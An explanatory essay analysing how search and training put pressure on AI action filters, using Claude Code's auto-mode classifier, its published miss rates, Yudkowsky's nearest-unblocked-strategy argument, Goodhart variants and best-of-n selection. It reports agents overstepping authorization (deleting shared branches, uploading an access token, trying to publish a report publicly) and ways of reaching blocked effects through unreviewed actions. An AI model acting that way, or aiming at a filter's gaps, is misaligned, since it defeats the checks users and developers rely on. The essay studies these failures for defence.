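# Where optimization pressure against an AI action filter comes from

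## Action filters and the nearest unblocked strategy

An action filter checks each action an AI agent proposes and allows or blocks it before it runs. The agent here is a language model that uses tools to complete a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files, fetching web pages or messaging other systems. Some of these actions do irreversible damage, and a person who has to approve every action soon stops looking closely, so developers have begun to use software to approve them instead.

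A filter can allow a harmful action (a miss) or stop a harmless one (a false block). Developers estimate how often each error occurs by running the filter on a fixed collection of actions. In use, some process selects the actions, and if that process responds to the filter's verdicts, it may come to favor actions that the filter wrongly allows. This is optimization pressure against the filter. The pressure may come from training in which the verdicts affect the agent's reward, software that draws proposals until one passes, an agent that makes a new plan after a block, or a person who tests the filter's limits and loosens it.

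### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is the running example because Anthropic has published both the design of its filter and the filter's error rates. The agent originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. In auto mode, a second language model, the classifier, gives or refuses approval instead. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) describes the design. Since August 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in this mode (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

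The design responds to incidents logged inside the company. One agent deleted branches on a shared server after misreading an instruction, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal cluster. Anthropic calls this overeager behavior, meaning that the agent understands what the user wants but takes more initiative than the user would approve. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, 2026) treats it as an authorization problem, distinct from lack of capability and from prompt injection, in which text planted in a file or web page hijacks the agent.

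A proposed action passes through up to three tiers. The first allows tools that cannot change anything, such as file reading and text search, and any commands the user has written rules to allow. These actions run immediately. Rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code stop applying in auto mode, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier. The second tier covers writes and edits to files inside the project directory, which also run without review because a programmer can inspect them later through version control. The third tier is the classifier, which reviews everything else: shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, the launch of subordinate agents, and file operations outside the project.

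The classifier works in two stages. The first outputs a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to err toward blocking, and any action it doesn't flag runs. Flagged actions go to the second stage, where the same model receives the same input and reasons in writing before deciding. Because the second stage receives only flagged actions, it removes false blocks and adds misses, but it can't catch anything the first stage let through.

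Anthropic also restricts the classifier's input to the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, meaning the commands themselves. It withholds the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot argue for approval, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed earlier, and it withholds the tools' results because hostile instructions arrive through them. When Anthropic added the prose and results, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. The classifier had the fewest misses when it received only tool calls, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for. A drawback of the restriction is that if an agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

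The system has changed since March. According to Anthropic's documentation from late 2026, the classifier also reads the project's file of standing instructions. Before a command that would discard unsaved changes, it gets a report on whether there are any. The default model is now Claude Sonnet 5, whereas the first version ran on Sonnet 4.6. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and continues the task.

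### What the error rates can support

Anthropic tested the first version on three sets of actions. In the third set, exfiltration means sending private data to an outside destination.

| Test set | Actions | Error counted | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
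| Synthetic exfiltration attempts | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate comes from a small sample, nine misses out of 52 actions, and its 95% confidence interval (Wilson) runs from about 9% to about 30%. The same calculation gives 0.3% to 0.5% for the false-block rate and 4.4% to 7.3% for the synthetic miss rate.

The 52 actions are not a random sample of the overeager actions that agents attempt, though even that wide interval assumes they are. Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed. Actions that people miss are probably also harder for a classifier to catch, in which case 17% is optimistic, but no published data settle this.

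In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. The user had said something that sounded like approval, such as a request to clean up a piece of work, and the classifier treated it as approval for a destructive step the user never named.

Qu found that Claude Code took overeager actions in 17.1% of a set of paired scenarios once the prompt no longer declared what the agent was authorized to do. That number is nearly identical to Anthropic's, but it measures how often an agent oversteps, whereas Anthropic's measures the share of oversteps that get past the filter.

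Later tests found different miss rates. In a study Anthropic reported in August 2026, auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, missing 11%. On synthetic attacks built by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a much higher miss rate. It used 128 prompts in which the user's intent was clear but the target, reach or risk of the action was not, and examined 253 resulting actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of those that exceeded the user's authorization (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). More than a third of the 253 actions never reached the classifier, but the miss rate among those that did was still 70.3%.

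Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between 17% and 81% to the workload and see no contradiction between the two figures. That seems right, and it means that auto mode has no single miss rate. The rate depends on both the filter and the proposal distribution, which is how likely an agent, left alone, would be to propose each possible action. New tasks or a new model change the distribution, and the miss rate changes with it. A search that responds to the filter's verdicts also shifts the distribution, towards actions the filter allows.

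### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, described that direction well before today's coding agents, in *Nearest unblocked strategy* on the explanatory website Arbital. The article considers an AI that picks whatever scores best by some criterion. Suppose the best-scoring option is X, but the designers dislike X and add a penalty term P meant to cover it and everything like it. The AI then picks the best option left, which may well be X′, the option most similar to X that P doesn't cover.

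His example is an AI with the goal of human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies with the garbage. The designers make it more capable, which gives it more options, and it starts planning to give people heroin. They deduct 100 points for any event in which the AI administers heroin, so it plans to give people cocaine instead. They penalize all prohibited drugs, and it considers researching a new one. They manage to define a category that covers every psychoactive drug the AI might force on people. It then plans to build a separate machine to administer the drugs, then to pay humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign so that people will take heroin voluntarily. After one more penalty, it goes back to helping with the garbage, and the problem seems solved. By the time it finds the option of altering human brains to produce their own opiates, it has become too capable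 for anyone to edit it against its will.

On round i, the AI has a utility function Uᵢ and settles on the attainable optimum Xᵢ. The designers add a penalty Pᵢ, which gives Uᵢ₊₁, and the new optimum looks acceptable while the set of options stays the same. When the set grows, Uᵢ₊₁ has another optimum, Xᵢ₊₁, which resembles Xᵢ but differs just enough to fall outside Pᵢ. This happens because whatever made Xᵢ score well is still in the utility function and makes similar options score well too. The AI doesn't need to resent the penalty or understand its purpose.

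Yudkowsky gives three preconditions for the nearest unblocked strategy problem. The AI must search by consequences, or in some other way that can arrive at a neighbor of X for the same reason it arrived at X. The domain must be too rich for anyone to list the neighbors. (In tic-tac-toe, a designer can forbid the center square and be certain that no other square plays almost the same role.) And the designers must lack an exact definition of what they value. Chess programs don't need endless patches because the rules define a win exactly.

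Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, questioned in the page's comments whether anyone would build a system that maximizes X apart from an ad hoc list of bad solutions. Such a system looked doomed to him for many reasons, and he expected reasonable people to work on other designs. Yudkowsky suspected that advanced agents would end up maximizing over rich spaces anyway, and he agreed to state on the page that the problem depends on this. A coding agent behind a filter falls somewhere between the two positions. Nobody specified a quantity for it to maximize, but its developers did give the filter a list of exclusions, and the list has grown. Anthropic's account of March 2026 mentions more than twenty default block rules, while the documentation of late 2026 has more than forty entries, several of them tied to the software version that introduced them. This growth resembles the patching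 in the story, though the two counts may not use the same unit, and a new entry need not be a response to an agent that found its way past an old one.

### When the block sits outside the agent

Yudkowsky wrote about penalty terms inside an agent's goals, whereas an action filter leaves the goals unchanged. An agent with a penalty maximizes U(a) + P(a) over all actions a, where P is negative for the penalized actions. If the agent has a filter instead, it maximizes the original U(a) over the actions the filter allows. A penalty is finite, so an AI that expects 150 points from heroin will still choose it despite a 100-point penalty, while a filter blocks it regardless of its expected score. But if the penalty is large enough and covers the same actions as the filter, both problems have the same solution, so the core of Yudkowsky's argument also applies to filters.

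An agent with P in its own utility function consults the boundary whenever it ranks its options, but an agent behind an external filter may have no information about the filter until it blocks an action. If the filter has never blocked the agent, and the agent has never trained against it or read about it, the agent has no reason to favor actions that fall in the filter's gaps. An external filter comes under optimization pressure only if its verdicts can affect the agent's search, for example through training or through a refusal in the middle of a task.

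A classifier also fails in more ways than a penalty term does. A penalty term, at least in the story, fails where its definition leaves something out. A classifier has gaps of that kind too, but it also misjudges cases that its rules cover, as with the mistakes about consent.

### What makes one action near another

The phrase "most similar option" assumes some measure of similarity, and tool calls have no natural one. Wording is a poor guide because the same command can have very different effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a command to clear out old build products and recompile, run in two workspaces. In one it removes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in the other it deletes the source code and the project's whole history, because a file in that workspace defines the clean-up step differently. Different actions can also have the same effect.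 Ji and colleagues report that agents routinely achieved the effect of a reviewable command through a different kind of action that never reached the classifier.

Nearness therefore has to be measured by effect. The filter blocked an action because of some harm, such as the loss of the files or the exposure of a secret, and another action is near if it causes the same harm. A nearest-unblocked action is an allowed action that keeps the harmful effect for which the filter blocked, or would have blocked, a similar one. The definition includes "would have blocked" because an agent that has learned which actions get blocked may never propose the original action. Every nearest-unblocked action is a miss, but a miss with no such relation to a block is not a nearest-unblocked action. If the original block was false, a second route to the same result does no harm and does not count.

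Developers want agents to look for safe alternatives, which are allowed actions that serve the task without the effect the filter exists to prevent. Wu and colleagues built a filter called Caper, which runs each command in a restorable workspace and evaluates the command's effects. When Caper blocks a command, it returns an instruction to find a safer action and not to repeat the operation in another form.

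An agent at Anthropic failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. If the agent had instead tried a second public site and the filter had allowed it, that would have been a nearest-unblocked action, however different the site and the command, because outsiders could still have read the report. Saving the report on the user's own machine and telling the user about the failed upload would have been a safe alternative.

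In a less clear case, a user asks an agent to clean up old branches (parallel lines of work in a code repository), and the agent tries to delete a batch of them from the shared server. Anthropic gives this as an example of what auto mode should block, since the deletion is irreversible, the request was vague, and the user may have meant only the local copies. Suppose the agent then deletes only the shared branches whose changes are already in the main line, and the filter allows it. If the filter is meant to prevent the loss of work, this is a safe alternative, because no work is lost. If it is meant to keep agents from altering shared resources without permission, the harmful effect remains and the action is a nearest unblocked strategy. Anthropic's explanation cites both irreversibility and vagueness, so it doesn't settle which classification is right.

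Anthropic's configuration reference divides the classifier's blocks into hard blocks, which no request can lift, and soft blocks, which are lifted when the user directly describes the exact action. The same deletion can therefore be harmful or harmless depending on what the user said beforehand, and the classifier makes most of its known mistakes on this distinction. Researchers who grade agents face the same difficulty. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) used a language model to judge whether the effect or purpose of an agent's action was to get around a protection, and had it mark a verdict as a "tough call" when the action was close to the limit of what the user had authorized. It would help to record such cases separately when counting nearest-unblocked actions.

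### Three conditions

A filter can miss a harmful action with no search at work, as a tired reviewer can. Nearest-unblocked behavior arises when three conditions hold together:

1. The search serves an aim that the blocked action also served.
2. The search continues after the block, or it already takes the block into account.
3. A reachable miss serves that aim better than any safe alternative does.

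The aim doesn't have to be harmful. In overeager behavior, it is the user's own task. The first condition fails when, for example, planted text on a web page prompted the blocked action and the agent then returns to the user's task. Its later actions may still be bad, but they no longer serve the attacker's purpose.

The second condition fails if a block ends the session and nothing from that session reaches the agent again. It can hold even without a block in the current session if earlier verdicts shaped the agent in training.

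The third is a comparison. Let s(a) stand for how well action a serves the aim, effort included, by whatever standard drives the search. Among the actions that the agent can reach and the filter allows, the condition is

max s(a) over actions that keep the harmful effect > max s(a) over safe alternatives.

This inequality determines which action is chosen if the search picks the maximum, but only makes that action more likely if the search samples. In the upload incident, a public site delivers the report to its readers and a file on the user's machine does not, so a search that scores only delivery ranks the public site higher. A search that also gives weight to confidentiality would not rank it higher.

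A more capable agent can reach more actions, which may raise either side of the inequality. Misses raise the left side. False blocks lower the right side by removing safe alternatives, so a filter cannot reduce the pressure on itself just by blocking more. Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless counterparts to a set of dangerous tasks. On Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks, auto mode's classifier blocked 31.9% of the harmless actions it reviewed and allowed most of the harmful ones. This combination of errors meets the third condition more easily than a high miss rate alone would.

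## How to measure the strength of a search against a filter

Whether an agent takes a nearest-unblocked action also depends on how strong the search is. A training run of a million episodes is far more likely to settle on a gap in a filter than software that draws one more proposal after a block, even when both face the same gap. No single number compares the two well, so it helps to know how many tries the search gets, how much information each verdict gives, whether the search learns from one try to the next, and how far the final distribution of actions is from the original one.

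### An example with four actions

Suppose an agent has to deliver a report and can do so in a way that exposes the report to outsiders. The agent has four possible actions.

| Action | What it does | Filter's verdict | Probability of proposal | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Delivers the report and exposes it | Blocked | 0.30 | 10 |
| A′ | Delivers the report and exposes it by another route | Allowed (a miss) | 0.02 | 9.5 |
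| B | Delivers the report safely but more slowly | Allowed | 0.40 | 7 |
| C | Stops and asks the user | Allowed | 0.28 | 2 |

All of these numbers are assumed. They describe no real agent or filter.

A′ is the nearest-unblocked action, and it beats the best safe alternative, 9.5 to 7. The filter looks good on the original proposals. Harmful actions make up 0.32 of the total and the filter stops 0.30, so it misses about 6% of them. If the agent proposed only A′, the miss rate would rise to 100% even with the filter unchanged.

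### Optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky proposed a way to quantify search in two 2008 blog posts, *Optimization* (September) and *Measuring Optimization Power* (October). The method is to rank all possible outcomes by the optimizer's preferences, then find the probability that an outcome at least as good as the actual one would have occurred without any optimization. The optimization power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of one over that probability. A process that hits a one-in-a-million target has exerted about 20 bits of optimization power.

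In the example, the actions that score at least as well as A′ are A and A′, with a combined probability of 0.32, so reaching A′ takes only 1.6 bits. If only allowed actions count, A′ has 0.02 of the remaining 0.70 probability, and reaching it takes 5.1 bits. The figure triples because the baseline has changed, so a bit count for a search against a filter means little without its starting distribution.

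A commenter on the September post pointed out a more basic problem. If nobody counts the evaluations, the "best" algorithm is usually an exhaustive search. Yudkowsky had already suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used, but as a measure of intelligence, which he defined as efficient optimization. Commenters on *Measuring Optimization Power* also objected that trials weren't counted. One reader imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin does not come up heads. The AI vaporizes the coin and then builds a vast power plant around the sun to keep checking, yet by Yudkowsky's measure it exerts about one bit of optimization.

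Another commenter, rereading the post years later, separated power from effort. An observer can see power in the outcome, while effort, which the commenter equated with optimization pressure, depends on the particular searcher and the work it does. By the 2008 definition, an agent that proposes A′ first, by luck, has the same optimization power as one that reaches A′ after 400 blocks. A developer who wants to know whether the filter will hold also needs to know how many times the agent was blocked before it reached A′.

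### Tries, and whether lessons persist

If an agent makes n independent proposals from the original distribution, the chance that A′ appears among them is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which passes one half at n = 35. This requires no learning, and the chance is the same whether the agent makes the 35 proposals one after another or all at once.

The order of trials matters when each one builds on the last. A commenter on the 2008 post suggested counting both the trials and the generations of trials. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimized language models against a reward model, which scores outputs. They compared best-of-n selection, which has one generation, with reinforcement learning, which has many. Best-of-n selection draws n outputs from the original model and keeps the one with the highest score, so the search stays close to that model however large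 n gets. In reinforcement learning, each step adjusts the model that the previous step produced, so the changes accumulate.

Lessons from a block can also vary in how long they last. A search with no memory keeps proposing A 30% of the time, and the filter keeps blocking it. An agent that has the first block in its context can drop A for the rest of the task, but it starts afresh in the next session unless it kept notes. Training can stop the model from proposing A, and every copy of the trained model then behaves differently from its first action. A hundred blocks in the first case may have less effect than one in the second, so a log of blocks is a poor measure of pressure unless it also records how the information from each block was used.

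### What a verdict reveals

An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, so rare events carry more. If a filter allows 99% of proposals and the agent has no idea which ones it will block, an allowed action carries 0.014 bits and a block carries about 6.6. The average over all verdicts is

0.99 × log₂(1/0.99) + 0.01 × log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 0.08 bits.

This average, called the binary entropy, reaches its maximum of one bit when the filter blocks half of all proposals. In the four-action example, where the filter blocks 30% of proposals, the average verdict carries 0.88 bits and a block carries 1.7 bits. When a filter rarely blocks, each approval carries little information, and most of what an agent can learn comes from the few blocks.

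These figures measure surprise, so they depend on what the agent already expects. If the agent can tell that deleting a database is riskier than listing a directory, a block on the deletion gives it less than 6.6 bits of information. If a consistent filter blocks the same action again in the same circumstances, the agent learns nothing new.

A block can give the agent much more information if it comes with a stated reason, as it does in auto mode. If a filter had forty block rules, all equally likely to apply, naming the rule that applied would add 5.3 bits and bring the total for a block to about 12. A free-text explanation could add more. The extra information can help the agent find a safe alternative rather than a miss, because a reason that names the harm shows what the alternative must avoid. The instruction that Caper attaches to its blocks has that purpose.

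When a verdict is used as a training reward, each episode also provides little information. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a library used to train language models, puts it at roughly one bit per episode for policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for such models. A yes-or-no reward can carry at most one bit. Pretraining on text, by contrast, gets a training signal from every token, and an episode may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. But getting little information per episode does not necessarily make training against a filter a weak form of search.

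*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, argues that this conclusion does not follow. Reinforcement learning often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in hundreds or thousands of steps, sometimes with strong gains after ten. Training the model further on its own successful attempts works less well, even though it uses a signal from every token. The essay's explanation is that the reward's few bits all concern success at the task, while most of the bits in text prediction concern irrelevant details.

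The essay offers no experiment to test the explanation, but it describes a limit that applies to the filter case. Reinforcement learning works when the required change is only a few bits away from what the model already does. It fails when the model almost never produces the rewarded behavior, because then there is nothing to reinforce. A′ already makes up 2% of proposals, so making it certain takes a change of 5.6 bits. Because updates are noisy, a real training run would need many more than six episodes, but learning only one bit per episode would not prevent a change this small. The essay also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the reward specifies exactly what the trainers want. A reward that included a filter's verdicts would be just as specific, but it would also reward the model for exploiting the filter's errors.

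### How far the distribution has moved

The standard measure of how much a search has changed an agent's behavior is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If p(a) is the probability of action a in the original distribution and q(a) its probability after the search, then

D(q‖p) = Σ q(a) log( q(a) / p(a) ),

with the sum taken over all actions. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits. Natural logarithms, which most papers use, give it in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. It has a close connection to Yudkowsky's measure: if a search confines the agent to a set of actions that originally had probability P, and leaves their relative proportions alone, the KL divergence is log₂(1/P).

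KL divergence measures how far an agent's distribution has moved, but not in which direction. Suppose two agents start from the distribution in the example. The first becomes so cautious that it always stops to ask. The second comes to propose A′ half the time and keeps its other actions in their old proportions.

| Agent | A | A′ | B | C | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
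| Original | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Always asks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.84 bits |
| Proposes A′ half the time | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.84 bits |

The two agents have moved exactly the same distance, but the first never does harm. The second proposes a harmful action about two thirds of the time, and the filter misses 77% of those actions.

The divergence still puts an upper limit on how often an agent takes A′. Keeping the other actions in their old proportions raises the probability of A′ with the least KL divergence, so an agent that has moved 1.84 bits cannot be taking A′ more than half the time. Anyone who can estimate how common misses were at the start can calculate the worst case for a given divergence. To find out whether it has happened, they have to measure how common misses are now. In the second agent, misses are 25 times as common as they were at the start.

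Comparisons between different kinds of search are even less reliable. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. The divergence grew roughly with the logarithm of n under best-of-n, and approximately with the square of the number of steps under reinforcement learning. They concluded that nobody should use KL divergence to compare amounts of optimization across methods. A model can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without any gain, and a small, well-aimed change can transform its behavior. When they plotted results against the score being optimized instead, the two methods looked much more alike. For a search against a filter, the matching quantity would be the task score among allowed actions, or the reward if the filter's verdicts affect it.

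Researchers often calculate the divergence for best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n, in nats, instead of measuring it. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws produce it, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. Even always returning the better output would give a divergence of only one bit, so the true divergence never exceeds one bit for any n, whereas the formula gives 8.5 bits at n = 1,000.

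The formula is accurate when every individual output is rare, as with long passages of text. Whether it suits an action filter depends on what counts as one action. Commands written out in full are nearly all rare, but the effects that matter may fall into a few classes, as they do in the example. An agent that only rewords its commands could greatly change the distribution over commands without changing the distribution over effects. The distribution over effects is the better one to track, because a nearest-unblocked action is similar to the blocked one in its effect. However, tracking it requires someone to classify the effects.

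### Stumbling on errors and aiming at them

None of these measures shows whether a search exploits the filter's errors or just runs into them. Work on Goodhart's law helps distinguish the two. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), by the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant, splits the law into four mechanisms and uses basketball as an example. In regressional Goodhart, choosing players by height alone partly selects for something other than skill, because height goes with ability but the best player may be only 6′3″. In extremal Goodhart, the usual relationship breaks down at extreme values, as with the tallest man on record, who needed leg braces to walk. In adversarial Goodhart, players who know that scouts want height may lie about theirs. In causal Goodhart,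 people change the measurement without changing what it stands for.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) models the variants formally, using a setup that resembles an action filter. A regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a proxy M, and permits every state in which M is at least some threshold c. For a filter, G is an action's actual safety and M is the classifier's estimate of it.

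In the regressional case, M equals G plus noise. Raising the threshold makes the permitted actions safer on average, but some pass because noise raised their scores, which therefore overstate their safety. No imperfect filter can avoid this. A′ could well be an error of this kind, since the agent sometimes proposed it before any search began. In the extremal case, the search moves to actions unlike those on which the developers checked the filter, and M and G may no longer be correlated there. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument was built for.

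Both cases require only selection. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim classifies them as mistakes of over-optimization. The adversarial case requires a second party with its own goal, which chooses its actions knowing how the regulator will select.

Gao and colleagues used the same types to interpret their results. As they optimized harder against a small reward model, the score from a larger reward model, which stood in for human judgment, rose and then fell. Under their simplest noise model, regressional effects alone would have slowed the rise but never reversed it, so they attributed the fall mainly to extremal effects. They left out adversarial effects because they considered their GPT-3-family models too weak to manipulate the small reward model. Developers can't assume that the agents now working behind action filters are too weak to manipulate the filters.

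*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the taxonomy defines the adversarial type by the presence of an agent and the other types by statistics. With filters, this makes it hard to classify a case from the log of allowed actions, because A′ appears there whether software selected it or the agent searched for it. The agent's proposals are more informative. If software picks the best allowed action from many independent draws, A′ may be selected almost every time while the agent continues to propose it at a rate of 0.02. If the agent uses past verdicts to look for a gap in the filter, the rate at which it proposes A′ should rise.

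Training makes this test less clear, because it changes the proposals of an agent that may know nothing about the filter. This fits the category Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect, after a story in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. In this category, a regulator offers an incentive, and the agent's goal becomes its old goal plus the regulator's metric. Rewarding an agent for getting actions past the filter changes its goal in the same way. The reward is the same whether the filter correctly approves an action or misses a bad one, so an agent that had no reason to evade the filter before training is now rewarded when the filter misses.

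The remedies also differ by type. Garrabrant recommends using a more accurate proxy to reduce regressional errors. To avoid extremal errors, he recommends choosing an option that scores well, but not so well that it falls outside familiar cases. Against an adversary, he suggests keeping the proxy secret, though he does not expect this to work if the adversary is superintelligent. An action filter is hard to keep secret even from a much weaker agent, because the agent learns which of its actions are blocked, and each unexpected block reveals part of the rule.

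## Resampling and best-of-n selection

Some searches against a filter involve no learning by the agent. The software around the agent draws several proposals and decides which one runs. In resampling, the software keeps drawing until the filter allows a proposal. In best-of-n, it draws n proposals and runs the allowed one with the highest score. The two procedures differ greatly in how often they end in a miss.

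### Resampling

Let p(a) be the probability that the agent proposes action a in a given situation, and let w be the total probability of the actions that the filter allows there. If the filter always gives the same verdict on the same action, and the software draws until something passes, the action that runs has the distribution

q(a) = p(a)/w if the filter allows a, and 0 otherwise.

This is the proposal distribution conditioned on the action being allowed. Every allowed action becomes more likely by the same factor, 1/w, whether it is a miss or a safe alternative.

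In the earlier example, an agent has to deliver a report. The filter blocks action A, which makes up 30% of proposals, so w is 0.70. A′, which exposes the report by a route the filter misses, rises from 2% to 2.9%. B, the slower safe delivery, rises from 40% to 57%, and C, asking the user, from 28% to 40%.

Beirami and colleagues analyze this procedure under the name rewind-and-repeat. They prove that its KL divergence from the original distribution is log(1/w), which is 0.36 nats in the example. They also show that if the software needs M draws to get an allowed action, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), taken as zero when M = 1, equals the divergence on average. A developer could therefore estimate the divergence from a record of retry counts, without knowing w.

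Allowing more retries barely raises the chance that A′ runs. With at most k draws, that chance is (0.02/0.70) × (1 − 0.3ᵏ), which is 2% for one draw, 2.6% for two and never more than 2.9%. The extra draws mostly reduce the chance that nothing runs.

The factor 1/w grows as the filter blocks more. Auto mode blocked 0.4% of Anthropic's ordinary tool calls, which gives a factor of about 1.004, but that average covers many situations in which the filter has nothing to block. Where it blocks 95% of the agent's proposals, resampling can make a miss 20 times as likely. False blocks also raise the factor. If the filter in the example also blocked B, w would fall to 0.30 and A′ would run 6.7% of the time, even though the filter would miss no more actions than before.

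### Best-of-n

Best-of-n selection picks the allowed action with the highest score. In the example, A′ scores 9.5 and B scores 7, so the software runs A′ whenever it appears among the n draws, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Draws | Chance that A′ runs, resampling with up to this many draws | Chance that A′ runs, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 2.9% | 18% |
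| 100 | 2.9% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 2.9% | over 99.9% |

The agent and the filter are identical in the two columns. Only the rule for choosing among the allowed proposals differs.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL divergence of best-of-n is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.40 nats at n = 10 and 3.62 at n = 100. In the example, the true values are 0.96 and 3.12 nats if blocked actions count as the lowest-scoring ones.

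For safety, a more useful limit is that best-of-n can't make any action more than n times as likely. This follows from their formula for the selection probabilities. Let F(a) be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than a, and F⁻(a) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two actions have the same score, best-of-n selects a with probability F(a)ⁿ − F⁻(a)ⁿ. The gap between F(a) and F⁻(a) is p(a), and the slope of xⁿ is at most n between 0 and 1, so the probability of selecting a is at most n·p(a). A′ comes close to this limit at n = 10, where it is 9.1 times as likely as before. At n = 100 it is 43 times as likely, and it can't go beyond 50 times because its probability would exceed 1.

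The same limit holds for all misses taken together. If misses make up one proposal in a million, best-of-100 runs a miss at most once in 10,000 tasks, whatever the scores are. To use this limit, the developer needs a reliable estimate of how often the agent proposes a miss.

Resampling stays harmless only if the stopping rule doesn't depend on the task score. Suppose the software draws until an action passes the filter and scores at least 9. Only A′ qualifies, so the software runs A′ every time, after 50 draws on average. A program does something similar if it reruns a coding agent until the filter allows the change and the project's tests pass. Rewind-and-repeat, as Beirami and colleagues define it, also uses a reward threshold. They found that best-of-n gives a better result for the same KL divergence, but rewind-and-repeat raises the reward more for the same amount of computing, which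 may make it attractive to developers.

### When more selection makes the outcome worse

Best-of-n has a legitimate use because it also finds good actions. Suppose that, in the example, B is worth 7 to the user, C is worth 2, a task where nothing runs is worth 0, and A′ is worth −10 because of the exposure. With one draw, the expected value is 3.2. It rises to 5.1 at n = 4, as B is selected over C more often and fewer tasks end with nothing run. It then falls as A′ is selected more often, dropping below zero at n = 27 and reaching −7.7 at n = 100. The average task score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady improvement.

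Researchers have observed this rise and fall mostly in text responses ranked by a reward model. The results apply most directly to software that ranks proposed actions by a filter's estimate of their safety, because selection then favors actions whose safety the filter overestimates. With a pass-or-fail filter, the software ranks actions by task score instead, and the problem is that this score doesn't account for harm.

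In 2022, Gao and colleagues fitted separate curves to best-of-n and reinforcement learning. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the score from the large reward model that stood in for human judgment followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n,
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α determines the initial gain and β determines how quickly the smaller reward model's errors reduce it, with separate values for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β. The researchers chose its form from data up to n = 1,000, then tested its advance predictions up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning reached a higher peak than best-of-n, but at greater divergence. Using a larger model to write the responses did not increase exploitation of the smaller reward model, and the score peaked at almost the same divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment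 Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) give a theory of the best-of-n case in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually someone who overestimated the item. Similarly, the top-scoring response out of many is likely to be one that the reward model overrates. They prove that, under fairly broad conditions, the expected true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or reverses direction exactly once. If it rises and then falls, they call the pattern inference-time reward hacking and the turning point the hacking threshold. In the example, the threshold is n = 4.

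The HedgeTune algorithm estimates the threshold from samples that have both a proxy score and a true score. It can also tune a softer version of best-of-n, which picks one of the n responses at random, favoring higher scores. For an action filter, the true scores would have to come from people who can recognize a miss. If misses are rare, a modest sample may contain none, and the estimated threshold will then be too high.

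Two papers look at how to keep the benefit of large n. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the usual rise and fall in accuracy as n grows on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It then applies pessimism, a principle from reinforcement learning that discounts estimates with little support, and accuracy keeps improving. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) studies how the result of best-of-n depends on the upper tail of the reward distribution and on coverage, meaning whether the original model gives good responses a non-negligible probability. Coverage limits harm as well as benefit, because best-of-n cannot select a miss that the agent never proposes.

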